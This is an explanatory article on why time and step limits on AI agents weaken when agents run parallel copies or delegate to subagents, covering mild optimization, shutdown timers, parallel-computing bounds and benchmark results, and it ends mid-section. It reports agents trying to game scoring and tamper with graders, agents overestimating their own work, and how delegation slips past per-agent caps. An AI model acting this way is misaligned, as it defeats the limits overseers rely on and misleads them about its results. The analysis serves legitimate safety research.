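# How parallel copies and delegation weaken time and step limits on AI agents

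## What time and step limits on an agent are for, and what they count

An AI agent works through a task in cycles called steps. In each step, it reads its situation, takes an action such as searching the web or running a command, and reads the result. People who run agents commonly cap the number of steps or set a wall-clock limit, which stops the task once a set amount of time has passed since it started. The usual reasons are practical. *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends limits because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of finishing, or can issue a command that hangs indefinitely.

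Another reason to limit an agent's time or steps is safety. The stated goal of a task leaves things out, so an agent that searches hard for ways to score well on it may find a plan that scores very well but that nobody wanted. An agent that searches less should find fewer such plans. On this view, a time or step limit caps how hard the agent can optimize, and it would be worth having even if computing were free.

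An agent can start other agents, which complicates these limits. If ten copies search at once for an hour, they do about ten times as much searching as one would, and whether the limit still works depends on what it counts.

### The case for limiting effort

The idea is older than today's agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about it in the mid-2010s on Arbital, a reference website covering AI alignment. He was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle most kinds of problem. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a system that carries out short-term goals its users give it, rather than making long-term plans of its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* points out that a job of limited scope needs only limited power, so the builders could in principle limit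 such a system to the power the job requires. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* summarizes this policy as "don't run the search", as opposed to running an enormous search and trying to make sure that it returns the right answer.

The wider aim is mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a mild agent asked to paint one car pink paints the car and stops, rather than covering the galaxy in pink cars to raise its score slightly. A short glossary entry by plex and TurnTrout (2020) ties the idea to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it.

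Searching through more plans can make an agent more likely to choose one that exploits a flaw in its goal. Suppose that one plan in a thousand exploits such a flaw, and that these plans outscore all the others. An agent that draws ten plans at random and takes the best has about a 1% chance of choosing one that exploits the flaw. If it draws a thousand, the chance is 63%.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), listed mild optimization among eight open problems. Taylor and colleagues could point to two existing practices that limit effort. Game makers restrict how many moves ahead the computer looks, so that people can enjoy playing against it. People who train learning systems often stop the training early, because a system that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data. Neither practice relies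 on a measure of optimization, and Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how to measure it. Time and step limits also stand in for such a measure, by capping something countable that search uses up.

A time or step limit can fail to rule out extreme plans even when the agent works alone. Taylor and colleagues observed that a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success may first consider making as many as physically possible. That plan meets the goal and takes hardly any search to find. A limit therefore helps only to the extent that ordinary plans come up before extreme ones. Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, tries to build in a preference for ordinary actions. It ranks the available actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. No action can become more than a hundred times likelier than it would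 be in an ordinary random draw, so if ordinary draws are very rarely harmful, the quantilizer's picks are rarely harmful too. It is hard, however, to find a pool of actions that is safe to draw from and whose top 1% still solves the task.

There is decent evidence that a budget restricts what present-day agents find. AISI and the security firm Irregular gave recent models cybersecurity tasks with different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. With budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical test settings allow, the models succeeded more often and solved some tasks that no earlier run had solved. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes the same pattern on seven benchmarks, with newer models gaining the most. These tests measure skill and were not designed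 to count extreme plans, but they support the safety case's premise that an agent with a smaller budget finds less. They also show that a tight budget rules out some useful solutions.

A deadline written into an agent's goal constrains it much less than a limit on effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "Sorcerer's Apprentice", which is ordered to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm, and 0 otherwise. A broomstick that maximizes its expected score will keep pouring until the workshop floods, well before 1pm, even though the goal looks bounded. It can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras might be faulty, and another bucket of water very slightly raises the probability that it is. In the film, Mickey Mouse then attacks the broomstick, which repairs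 itself and builds subagents that keep pouring.

One can tell the broomstick to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. That removes the pressure towards endless effort, but a plan that floods the workshop still qualifies, as does a plan to build a second machine that optimizes without restraint. Arbital treats this kind of delegation as the central unsolved part of mild optimization, because building an unrestrained optimizer may take the first agent very little effort but should still not count as mild. Taylor and colleagues raised the same problem in 2016. They wrote that if designers could keep a system from outsourcing its computation, it might be possible to tune the system until it could only just achieve good-enough results, without worrying that it would acquire more resources and start maximizing again. They were concerned with hypothetical machines, but ordinary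 agent software now includes functions for handing work to another agent.

### Agents with a stopping time in their goals

A wall-clock limit ends a run from outside, whatever the agent's goals are. Another line of work makes ending the run part of the agent's goal. It starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, which implies that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to avoid shutdown. In response, *You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow*, a December 2022 forum post by a researcher who writes as davidad, proposes a shutdown timer (GreaterWrong, 2022).

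Suppose a task's total reward is between 0 and *M*, and the agent receives a penalty of *k* times *M* if it is still running when its time is up. A policy that is certain to shut down in time has an expected reward of at least 0. A policy that overruns with probability *q* has an expected reward of at most *M* − *qkM* after the penalty, which is negative when *q* exceeds 1/*k*. So if *k* is 1,000 and some policy is certain to shut down in time, the best policy overruns with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

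Since nothing after the deadline affects the score, the agent has no reason to talk people out of stopping it or to bypass the timer. davidad, now a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, adds that this may not hold if training produces an agent whose real goals differ from the ones its designers wrote down.

A time limit provides a real but narrow benefit. An agent with ten minutes to fold laundry has no use for a scheme that takes a day to produce results. It may still benefit from more processors, helpers and protection against early shutdown within those ten minutes. The timer also limits only that agent. It doesn't require the agent to put a timer on anything it starts, and it doesn't prevent a thousand copies from working during the same ten minutes.

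davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft that he has since largely replaced, planned for two levels of time-bounded agents. Top-level agents would run for days at a time, and human operators would decide whether to redeploy them. Those agents would delegate most of their tasks to narrower agents with much tighter time bounds, and the top-level model would decide whether to redeploy these. The tighter bounds limit how long each lower-level agent runs, but not how many run. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* also relies on bounded tasks to keep AI systems from seeking power, and it gives each task a budget as well as a time constraint. Each extra copy uses some of the budget but doesn't affect the deadline.

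Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes another way to make agents accept shutdown, by training them to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. He proves that, under some further conditions, such agents ignore how long they are likely to run. If the training works, they would not resist shutdown, but that alone would not limit how much they do beforehand.

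### Four things a limit can count

Suppose someone asks an agent to choose a restaurant for a retirement dinner. The agent has to run a separate search on each of ten restaurants, then write a summary comparing them. The searches don't depend on each other, so all ten can run at the same time, but the summary needs every result and must wait for the slowest search.

The agent can do all of this alone, or it can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the task. Here, each subagent could be a copy of the same model looking up a different restaurant, though a subagent can also run on a smaller and cheaper model. The agent tree is the first agent plus every subagent, copy and background process descended from it.

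Total computation, which computer scientists call work, is the number of operations the whole tree performs. Serial depth, also called span or critical path, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. If each box in the diagram counts as one operation, the dinner task has a total computation of 11 and a serial depth of 2.

An agent working alone reads the result of each search before starting the next, so its run is 11 steps deep even though the task requires only 2. An agent with ten subagents needs one extra step to hand out the searches, so its longest chain is 3 steps: hand out, search, summarize. The table assumes that every step takes one minute and that there are enough processors to run all the subagents at once.

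| What the limit counts | One agent, ten restaurants | Ten subagents, ten restaurants | A hundred subagents, a hundred restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Most steps by any one agent | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Serial depth of the tree | 11 steps | 3 steps | 3 steps |
| Total computation of the tree | 11 steps | 12 steps | 102 steps |

Between the last two columns, the search grows tenfold and only the bottom row changes. Limits of five minutes, five steps per agent, and five on serial depth all let the hundred-restaurant run finish, but a limit of 20 steps across the whole tree stops it.

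The other counts are still useful. Elapsed time determines how long someone has to monitor the agents, and it is the easiest to enforce. A cap on each agent's steps stops an agent that is stuck. Serial depth determines how far one result can build on another. A wide, shallow tree of agents can try a thousand first guesses but can't improve any of them many times. But the safety case is about the amount of search, and total computation is the closest measure of that.

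A per-agent limit starts a new count for each new agent, while a tree-wide limit keeps one count for the whole agent tree. A limit of "fifty steps" can mean either, and the difference is large once an agent has subagents.

The settings in real software only roughly match the four rows. AISI's software can limit clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. Working time is clock time minus time spent waiting, such as for a person's approval. It can undercount because background processes may keep running during a wait, and AISI advises users to always set a clock limit as well. A turn is one call to the model that produces a message. This is close to a step as defined here, but one turn can trigger several tool calls. Tokens and cost come closest to measuring total computation, but they count only what the models read and write, not what background programs compute.

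When one of these limits sits inside another, the software counts tokens, turns and cost towards both. For messages, it checks only the innermost limit, so a message limit can restrict a conversation but not a whole tree of agents. None of the six limits counts serial depth.

An agent can split up its work and do far more within a time limit without intending to evade it. If someone wants the restaurants compared within five minutes, splitting up the searches is the sensible way to do it, and an office assistant with colleagues to spare would do the same. Some developers train agents to work in parallel because it is faster. In five minutes, an agent working alone could look into four restaurants and write its summary, while the same agent with subagents could look into a hundred.

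## How much computation and search a time or step limit leaves open

The hundred-restaurant search fits into five minutes because the amount of computation a time limit allows depends on the hardware. If *p* processors each perform *r* operations a second, they can perform at most *p* × *r* × *T* operations in *T* seconds. Serial depth, the length of a chain in which each operation waits for the one before, is at most *r* × *T* however many processors there are, because such a chain can advance no faster than a single processor runs.

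The same arithmetic applies to steps. If an agent takes one step every ten seconds and the limit is an hour, it can take 360 steps working alone. A hundred agents running at once can take 36,000 steps, in chains of at most 360. If the operator switches to a model that runs twice as fast, all of these step counts double, even though the limit is still an hour. Elapsed time therefore bounds neither quantity until someone fixes both *p* and *r*. Assigning ten processors to a task fixes *p* only if the agent cannot obtain more.

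### How close an agent tree can come to the ceiling

Some operations must wait for others, which can leave processors idle, so the computation done on a real task may fall short of *p* × *r* × *T*. Brent's *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) proves a lemma that bounds the time lost to waiting. If a task has total computation *W* and serial depth *S*, and every operation takes one unit of time, then *p* processors can finish it in at most *W*/*p* + *S* units of time.

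The bound follows from sorting the operations into *S* levels. The first level holds every operation that can start immediately, the second holds those that need only results from the first, and so on. With *p* processors, a level of *w* operations takes *w*/*p* rounds, rounded up. Over all the levels, the *w*/*p* terms add up to *W*/*p*, and the rounding adds less than one round per level, so the total is less than *W*/*p* + *S*. Brent's version is slightly tighter, at *S* + (*W* − *S*)/*p*. No schedule can finish faster than *W*/*p* or *S*, so the simpler bound is never more than twice the best possible time.

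The search of ten restaurants, with one step to hand out the work and one to summarize, has a total computation of 12 steps and a serial depth of 3. If only four subagents can run at once, the searches need three rounds, and the whole run takes five minutes at one minute per step. The simple bound gives six minutes, and Brent's bound gives 5.25.

The bound is more useful for setting a limit when it is solved for total computation. Any task fits into time *T* if its total computation is at most *p* × (*T* − *S*), where *p* is the number of agents and *S* is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. With a hundred agents and time for 360 sequential steps, a task whose longest chain is 10 steps can total 35,000 steps, close to the ceiling of 36,000. If the longest chain is 180 steps, the task can still total 18,000. The ceiling is a realistic estimate of what a wide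 agent tree can do, unless most of the work has to happen in sequence.

Brent left out the time that processors spend fetching data and communicating. Agents have to write instructions for one another and read the reports that come back, so a real tree of agents gets less done than the bound suggests. This overhead never raises the bound, and better software could shrink it, so a cautious operator can ignore the overhead and plan for the bound.

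### A limit of 50 steps per agent

Suppose the limit is on steps instead of time, and each agent may take 50. The first agent starts 10 subagents, and each of those starts 10 more. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 agents, which can take up to 111 × 50 = 5,550 steps.

The serial depth depends on how the agents wait for one another. If all ten siblings start together, any chain passes through at most one agent on each of the three levels, so its length is at most 150 steps. If each agent waits for the previous one's result, a single chain can run through all 111 agents and all 5,550 steps. The table gives the same calculation for smaller and larger trees.

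| Levels of subagents | Agents | Most steps in total | Serial depth, siblings together | Serial depth, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One | 11 | 550 | 100 | 550 |
| Two | 111 | 5,550 | 150 | 5,550 |
| Three | 1,111 | 55,550 | 200 | 55,550 |

In every row, each agent stays within the limit of 50 steps. Because that limit does not restrict the number of subagents or levels of delegation, it does not bound total computation or serial depth. Capping how many agents run at once does not solve this, because agents can run one at a time, each passing its notes to the next.

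Adding a wall-clock limit would stop some of these trees. At ten seconds a step, 5,550 steps run one after another take more than 15 hours, so a one-hour limit would stop them. If siblings run at the same time, the same 5,550 steps take 25 minutes and would finish within the limit. Limiting both runs requires either a counter that covers the whole tree or caps on subagents and levels as well as on steps.

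Even a full count of steps can understate the computation. One step may be a command that starts an hour-long simulation, which performs billions of operations in sequence. The 5,550 steps measure how many times the agents can look at a result and decide what to do next.

### What the extra processors are worth

A hundred processors rarely make a fixed job a hundred times faster. Suppose a job takes one processor 100 minutes, and 10 of those minutes are work that must happen in sequence. A hundred processors cut the other 90 minutes to 0.9, so the job takes 10.9 minutes and runs about 9.2 times faster. With unlimited processors it would still take 10 minutes, so it can never run more than 10 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from an argument the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967. If *f* is the fraction of the job that processors can share and *p* is the number of processors,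 the speedup is 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*p*). Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if engineers made that function infinitely fast, the whole program would run at most four times faster.

The low ceiling that Amdahl's law puts on what copies can add makes a time limit safer only if the job stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argued that people hardly ever use a bigger computer to run the same problem faster. They keep the running time about the same and give the computer a bigger problem, such as a physical simulation on a finer grid. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Gustafson and his colleagues had three programs in which between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to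 200 for these programs on 1,024 processors. When the problems grew with the machine, the measured speedups were between 1,016 and 1,021.

In Gustafson's version, the time is fixed and the work grows to (1 − *f*) + *f* × *p* times what one processor could do, where *f* is now the share of the parallel run that all the processors spend working side by side. With *f* at 90% and a hundred processors, that is 90.1 times as much work, compared with a 9.2-fold gain when the job is fixed. A wall-clock limit fixes the time, so whoever sets one should expect the larger figure whenever the agent is free to widen its search.

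### Many tries at one task

Ninety times as much work is not necessarily ninety times as useful. The simplest way to use the extra work is to attempt the same task repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If an agent has a 1% chance of completing a task on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred, and 99% in five hundred.

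Tries by copies of one model are usually not independent, because the copies share gaps in knowledge. Suppose a model's average success rate across a set of tasks is 1%. If it has a 1% chance of solving each task on each independent try, a hundred tries solve 63% of the tasks. If it instead has a 2% chance on half of them and can never solve the rest, a hundred tries solve 43%, and no number of tries can solve more than 50%. Real sets of tasks lie between these extremes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which models how to divide a budget between making attempts and checking them, cites earlier work in which coverage, the share of tasks that at least one try solves, rises roughly as a power law in the number of tries. A wide spread in difficulty would explain that pattern, because more tries would keep solving harder tasks, but at a falling rate.

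A person or program also has to recognize the successful try. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), language models given enough tries produced at least one correct answer to more than 95% of the problems. The usual ways to choose an answer without knowing the correct one were to take the most common answer or to have a second model score them. Both methods stopped improving before 100 tries and often missed correct answers that the models had produced.

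A checker that makes mistakes also limits how accurate the agent can be. Suppose that each try is right with probability *q*, that a right answer always passes the check, that a wrong one passes with probability *e*, and that the agent keeps trying until something passes. The accepted answer is then right with probability *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *e*), which is about 50% if *q* and *e* are both 1%. This probability doesn't depend on the number of tries, so a larger budget cannot raise it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* for programs that must pass a set of tests. They find that when a wrong program that passes does some harm, the best number of tries is often below 10, because further tries add more harm than benefit.

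That result is reassuring about how much useful work parallel tries can add, but less reassuring about safety. A limit on effort is supposed to prevent plans that score well but that nobody wanted, and a wrong answer that passes the check is such a plan. Some unwanted goals also come with a nearly perfect checker. For example, someone who tries to break into a computer finds out whether it worked.

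Running more agents raises the chance of an accident. Suppose each agent in a tree has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something irreversible, such as deleting data that nobody has backed up. If 111 agents act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 10.5%. The formula for *n* tries applies here without any discount for selection, because no checker has to find the bad action for it to do harm. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes, the chance of at least one accident is lower, but when one agent makes a mistake, others are more likely to make it too.

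### How strongly the best of *n* tries selects

Taking the best of *n* tries is a form of optimization, and Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring its strength in bits. If all possible outcomes are ranked by preference, the number of bits is the number of times the set must be halved to leave only the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome in the top eighth counts as 3 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a solution that takes a million random tries to find, which is 19.9 bits.

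Picking the best of *n* tries can make a particular plan at most *n* times likelier than it is in a single try, a gain of at most log₂ *n* bits, where each bit is one doubling. A plan can be picked only if at least one try produces it, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance that a single try does. The limit is about 3.3 bits for ten tries, 6.6 for a hundred and 10 for a thousand, and raising it by one bit takes twice as many tries.

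The average effect is a little smaller than the maximum. The standard formula for the average is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* in units of natural logarithms, which comes to 8.5 bits for a thousand tries. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this formula with exact values for small examples, where the exact value levels off once the tries are almost certain to include the best answer available.

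Taking the best of a hundred tries has the same guarantee as the quantilizer described earlier, which picks from the top 1%. If one ordinary try in a million is harmful, the best of 5,550 tries has at most about a 0.6% chance of being harmful, even when the score always favors the harmful plan. This bound on harm is what matters for judging a limit, and it grows in direct proportion to the number of copies, while selection pressure in bits grows slowly.

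Bits of selection are a flawed measure of danger. *How to measure optimisation power* points out that they measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is, so an AI could find a solution ten thousand bits more obscure than a human's but only slightly better. An extreme plan that is easy to find is more worrying. In the paperclip example from the first section, such a plan was among the first to come to mind, so choosing it took hardly any bits.

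The bound of log₂ *n* also covers only a single round of choosing. Suppose an agent tree picks the best of ten drafts, writes ten revisions of the winner, picks the best of those, and then revises and picks once more. It has made 30 attempts in three rounds. Each round can add up to 3.3 bits, for a total of 10, while 30 attempts in one round would add at most 4.9. Serial depth lets a search build on its own results, which helps far more on some problems than on this one.

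### Problems that need a long chain

A lock has 20 switches, each of which can be up or down. When a switch is moved to the right position, the lock clicks, but only if all the switches before it are also right. Someone who sets the switches one after another needs at most 20 tries, because if a switch doesn't click in one position, the other must be correct. Helpers who must all try at the same moment, each on their own copy of the lock, would need more than a million tries to cover every combination. With two rounds, they would need 2,048 tries, 1,024 for the first ten switches and 1,024 for the rest. With four rounds, they would need 128.

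Each cut in the number of rounds requires far more tries than the last. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, makes this trade-off precise. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of operations that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Some problems in P have fast parallel solutions. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem parallel if a circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million items, the logarithm is about 20, so such a circuit might be 400 layers deep, while a serial method would need a million operations in a row. They call every other problem inherently serial.

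The standard example is the Circuit Value Problem, where the task is to find the output of a circuit of simple logic gates from its inputs. Working through the gates in order is easy, but each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it. The problem is P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be efficiently translated into it. A fast parallel method for solving it would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

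Liu and colleagues hypothesize that many important problems in machine learning are inherently serial, so that progress on them requires longer chains of computation as well as more parallel computation. Their support varies by case. Predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule, is P-complete for many rules. For planning a sequence of decisions, they construct particular problems in which even an approximately optimal strategy is inherently serial. For mathematical questions, they argue by analogy, comparing the arithmetic in a school problem, which must be done in a certain order, to the steps in evaluating a circuit. They also cite measurements in which longer reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter attempts that used the same number of tokens. Voting is a weak way to use parallel attempts, so that comparison is weaker evidence about what a well-organized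 agent tree could do.

If the hypothesis holds, a limit on serial depth puts some results out of reach of any realistic number of copies. Copies can still try to guess a whole chain at once, as the crowd did with the lock, but Liu and colleagues note that the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with its length. A chain of 20 two-way choices takes about a million guesses, and a chain of 50 takes about a million billion.

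Liu and colleagues attach three qualifications, each of which weakens the protection that a limit on depth provides. First, the results concern the hardest cases of a problem, and a parallel method may solve most of the cases that come up in practice. Second, an approximate answer may be easy to compute in parallel even when the exact one is not. Third, for problems harder than P, the amount of computation matters more than its depth. Searching for a password or a flaw in a program often resembles many separate tries, and a limit on depth slows that kind of work least. Liu and colleagues do not examine which harmful plans, if any, are inherently serial.

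### Trees of short-lived reasoners

In other theoretical results, which seem to point the other way, reasoners who each have very little time can together solve problems far beyond P.

The first of these results came from debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe two AI systems that take turns making short statements about a question. A human judge then decides which system was more truthful and useful. To study what debate could achieve in principle, they replace the human with a computer program that can handle only problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. They prove that if both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. These include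 searches through trees with exponentially many branches.

In their example, one debater, Alice, states how many primes are below a billion and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one half must be wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and test whether that number is prime. Alice wins every exchange if her first answer was correct.

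The judge's work is tiny compared with the computation behind the answer, and later results widen the gap. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for essentially everything an efficient debate can decide, the amount the judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question. A supervisor therefore cannot infer from a short exchange that little computation went into it.

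That computation still has to happen somewhere. Irving and colleagues allow the debaters unlimited computing power, but Alice can state the number of primes below a billion only if she, or something she consulted, has counted them. They call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also gives the honest debater a fixed running time, and still guarantees that arguing for the correct answer is the better strategy. In all these versions, the short limit applies to the judge, not the debaters.

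*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) extended the method to proposals that are closer to an agent tree. In one of them, HCH, a person has a short time to answer a question but may put smaller questions to copies of themselves, who work under the same rule and may consult further copies. In Hubinger's proof, each copy receives a description of a computer in the middle of a calculation, carries out one operation, and passes the updated description to the next copy. Although each copy does very little, the chain can finish any calculation whose memory fits into a message that one person has time to read, which covers all of PSPACE.

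His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, removes the limit on memory. Each copy answers one narrow question, such as what symbol stood in a certain place after operation number *i*, by asking a few copies about operation *i* − 1, so copies no longer need to receive the whole state of the computer. A number with a hundred binary digits is short enough to read but can identify an operation more than 10³⁰ steps into the computation. This version reaches EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. In a stronger version of HCH, copies can refer each other to texts too long for any one of them to read, and together they can solve every problem that a computer can solve.

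These proofs are consistent with the belief that some problems are inherently serial, because they don't shorten any chain of steps. Each reasoner works briefly, but the chain of reasoners is as long as the calculation, which is exponentially long for the hardest problems. HCH is the extreme case of the relay under a per-agent limit. A limit on the serial depth of the whole tree would end it early.

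The proofs also rest on assumptions that no real agent tree meets. Hubinger assumes that a copy's questions are answered correctly, instantly and without using any resources, and that training has produced a model that answers them perfectly, however much computation that takes. Real agents misread instructions and lose details when they summarize. If each handover has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error that nobody corrects, a relay of a thousand agents has only a 37% chance of finishing without one. A commenter on Hubinger's first post objected that physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, so nobody could build the perfect models that the proofs describe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what a method would do at its best, and that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, while people and machines have a fixed amount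 of time and memory.

The fixed amount matters most to someone setting a limit. At one call a second, a relay makes 86,400 calls in a day, or slightly more than 2¹⁶. At that rate, a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ operations would take longer than the Sun will last. A thousand relays running in parallel make a thousand times as many calls, but no single chain gets any further. Delegation lets a tree of agents exceed any limit that applies to each agent separately, but every call still has to run on a processor of finite speed before the time is up.

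## How much today's agents gain from working in parallel

A thousand agents can do up to a thousand times as much work in an hour as one agent, but their results may be only slightly better. Researchers have compared groups of agents with single agents in two ways, by giving both the same total number of tokens or by letting the group use more. Wall-clock and per-agent limits don't stop a group from using more tokens in total, so the second kind of comparison shows how much agents could gain by working in parallel under those limits. Comparisons at equal tokens show how much they could still gain by splitting up their work under a tree-wide limit.

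### Eight attempts at the same task

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and training a small language model to solve chess puzzles. Each model attempted every task eight times, with 4 to 18 hours per attempt depending on the task. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best result currently achievable. The scores come from hidden test cases, and the agents could practice only on a separate set of provided cases.

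Picking the attempt with the highest hidden score out of the eight raises the average score of each of the seven strongest models by 13.7 to 18.3 points. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest, goes from 54.6 to 68.3. The attempts are independent, so with enough hardware all eight take no longer than the slowest one. But a single attempt by Fable 5.2 uses 211 million tokens and costs $105 on average, so eight cost about $840. Extra attempts can also make up for a weaker model. Claude Opus 5.5 averages 41.6 on a single attempt, but its best of eight averages 58.4, which is above Fable's single-attempt average of 54.6.

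An agent cannot see the hidden scores, so it has to choose among its attempts using other information. On 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues could also score each attempt on the provided cases. Averaged over all 14 models, a random attempt got 25.8 points on the hidden cases, the attempt that did best on the provided cases got 32.2, and the attempt that did best on the hidden cases got 38.0. Choosing by the provided cases therefore achieves about half of the possible gain. This share was about the same for two to eight attempts.

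The share an agent keeps depends on how closely its tests resemble the hidden ones. It was 71% in physical engineering and in machine learning, 48% in scientific computing and 34% in software. It was 99% for the chess task, where the practice puzzles were of the same kind as the hidden ones. In a task on detecting faults in machine bearings, every attempt scored perfectly on the practice data, so the agent could not use those scores to choose between attempts, and the share was zero. About one software attempt in seven passed every provided check and then scored zero on the hidden cases. Stroebl and colleagues argue that no number of extra tries can remove such false passes.

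The agents also overestimated their own work. When Cole and colleagues asked the models to forecast their hidden scores from the logs of their runs, the forecasts were 21 points too high on average. In a follow-up on two tasks, agents got another hour to improve finished work, and half were also told to test every change against the existing version. The agents told to test their changes returned the work unchanged more often, in 18% of runs compared with 3%, but their scores were no better.

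Weak self-checking makes extra attempts less useful but no safer. Cole and colleagues found that agents tried to game the scoring in 38 of the 2,912 runs, or 1.3%. At that rate, a hundred independent runs have a 73% chance of including at least one such attempt. Agents that tampered with the grading program never raised their scores, because the grading used its own clean copy.

### What agents do with a deadline

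Cole and colleagues also ran six of the models with shorter time limits, from 1/128 of each task's full limit to half of it. For an eight-hour task, the shortest limit is less than four minutes. Every model scored higher each time the limit doubled.

| Share of the full time | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 1/32 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 4.9 | 14.7 |
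| 1/8 | 22.1 | 27.6 | 14.4 | 26.6 |
| 1/2 | 43.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| All | 54.6 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 41.2 |

A time limit therefore holds back an agent that works alone, as AISI's tests with token budgets also suggested, but models differ in how much work they fit into the limit. The two GPT models worked almost to the end of every limit and often started commands in the background so they could keep working while they waited for results. In a sample of runs at an eighth of the full time, 31% of Astra's commands and 37% of Sol's started a background job, compared with 16% for Fable and 13% for Opus. At the shorter limits, a typical GPT run spent at least 93% of its time on calls to the model. A typical Claude run spent between 32% and 73% of its time on them, and much of the rest waiting for commands to finish.

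This habit may help explain why Astra beat Fable by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, although the models differ in many other ways. It also means an agent with no subagents can do several things at once, so limiting only the number of agents does not rule out parallel work.

A shorter deadline can make an agent do less work even when the agent finishes well before it. When the instructions for the aircraft task gave Opus eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher, even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the four-hour deadline, Opus typically stopped after about an hour. Another model, GLM-5.3, worked for the same length of time and scored the same whether its deadline was eight hours or sixteen. Stating a shorter deadline therefore reduces the effort of some models, but an operator cannot assume that it will have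 this effect on a new model.

### Teams that divide up research

An agent tree can divide a task instead of repeating it, as in the restaurant search. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a research system in which a lead agent sends out subagents to search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

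*How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, an article by theaiengineer, reports that Anthropic's system runs three to five subagents at once and cuts research time by 90% on complex questions. Five subagents alone can't make a job ten times faster, so part of the speedup presumably came from elsewhere, such as each subagent running several searches at once.

This comparison did not hold token use equal. The analyst firm Constellation Research reports Anthropic's figures that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent would. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The team may have done better mostly because it searched more, and a wall-clock limit does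 not prevent that kind of gain.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, made a more controlled comparison on BrowseComp, running each model with and without subagents under the same budget. They also counted the total steps in the agent tree and the steps on its longest chain, which is its serial depth. The last column divides the total by the serial depth, so a tree that does nothing in parallel gets a 1.

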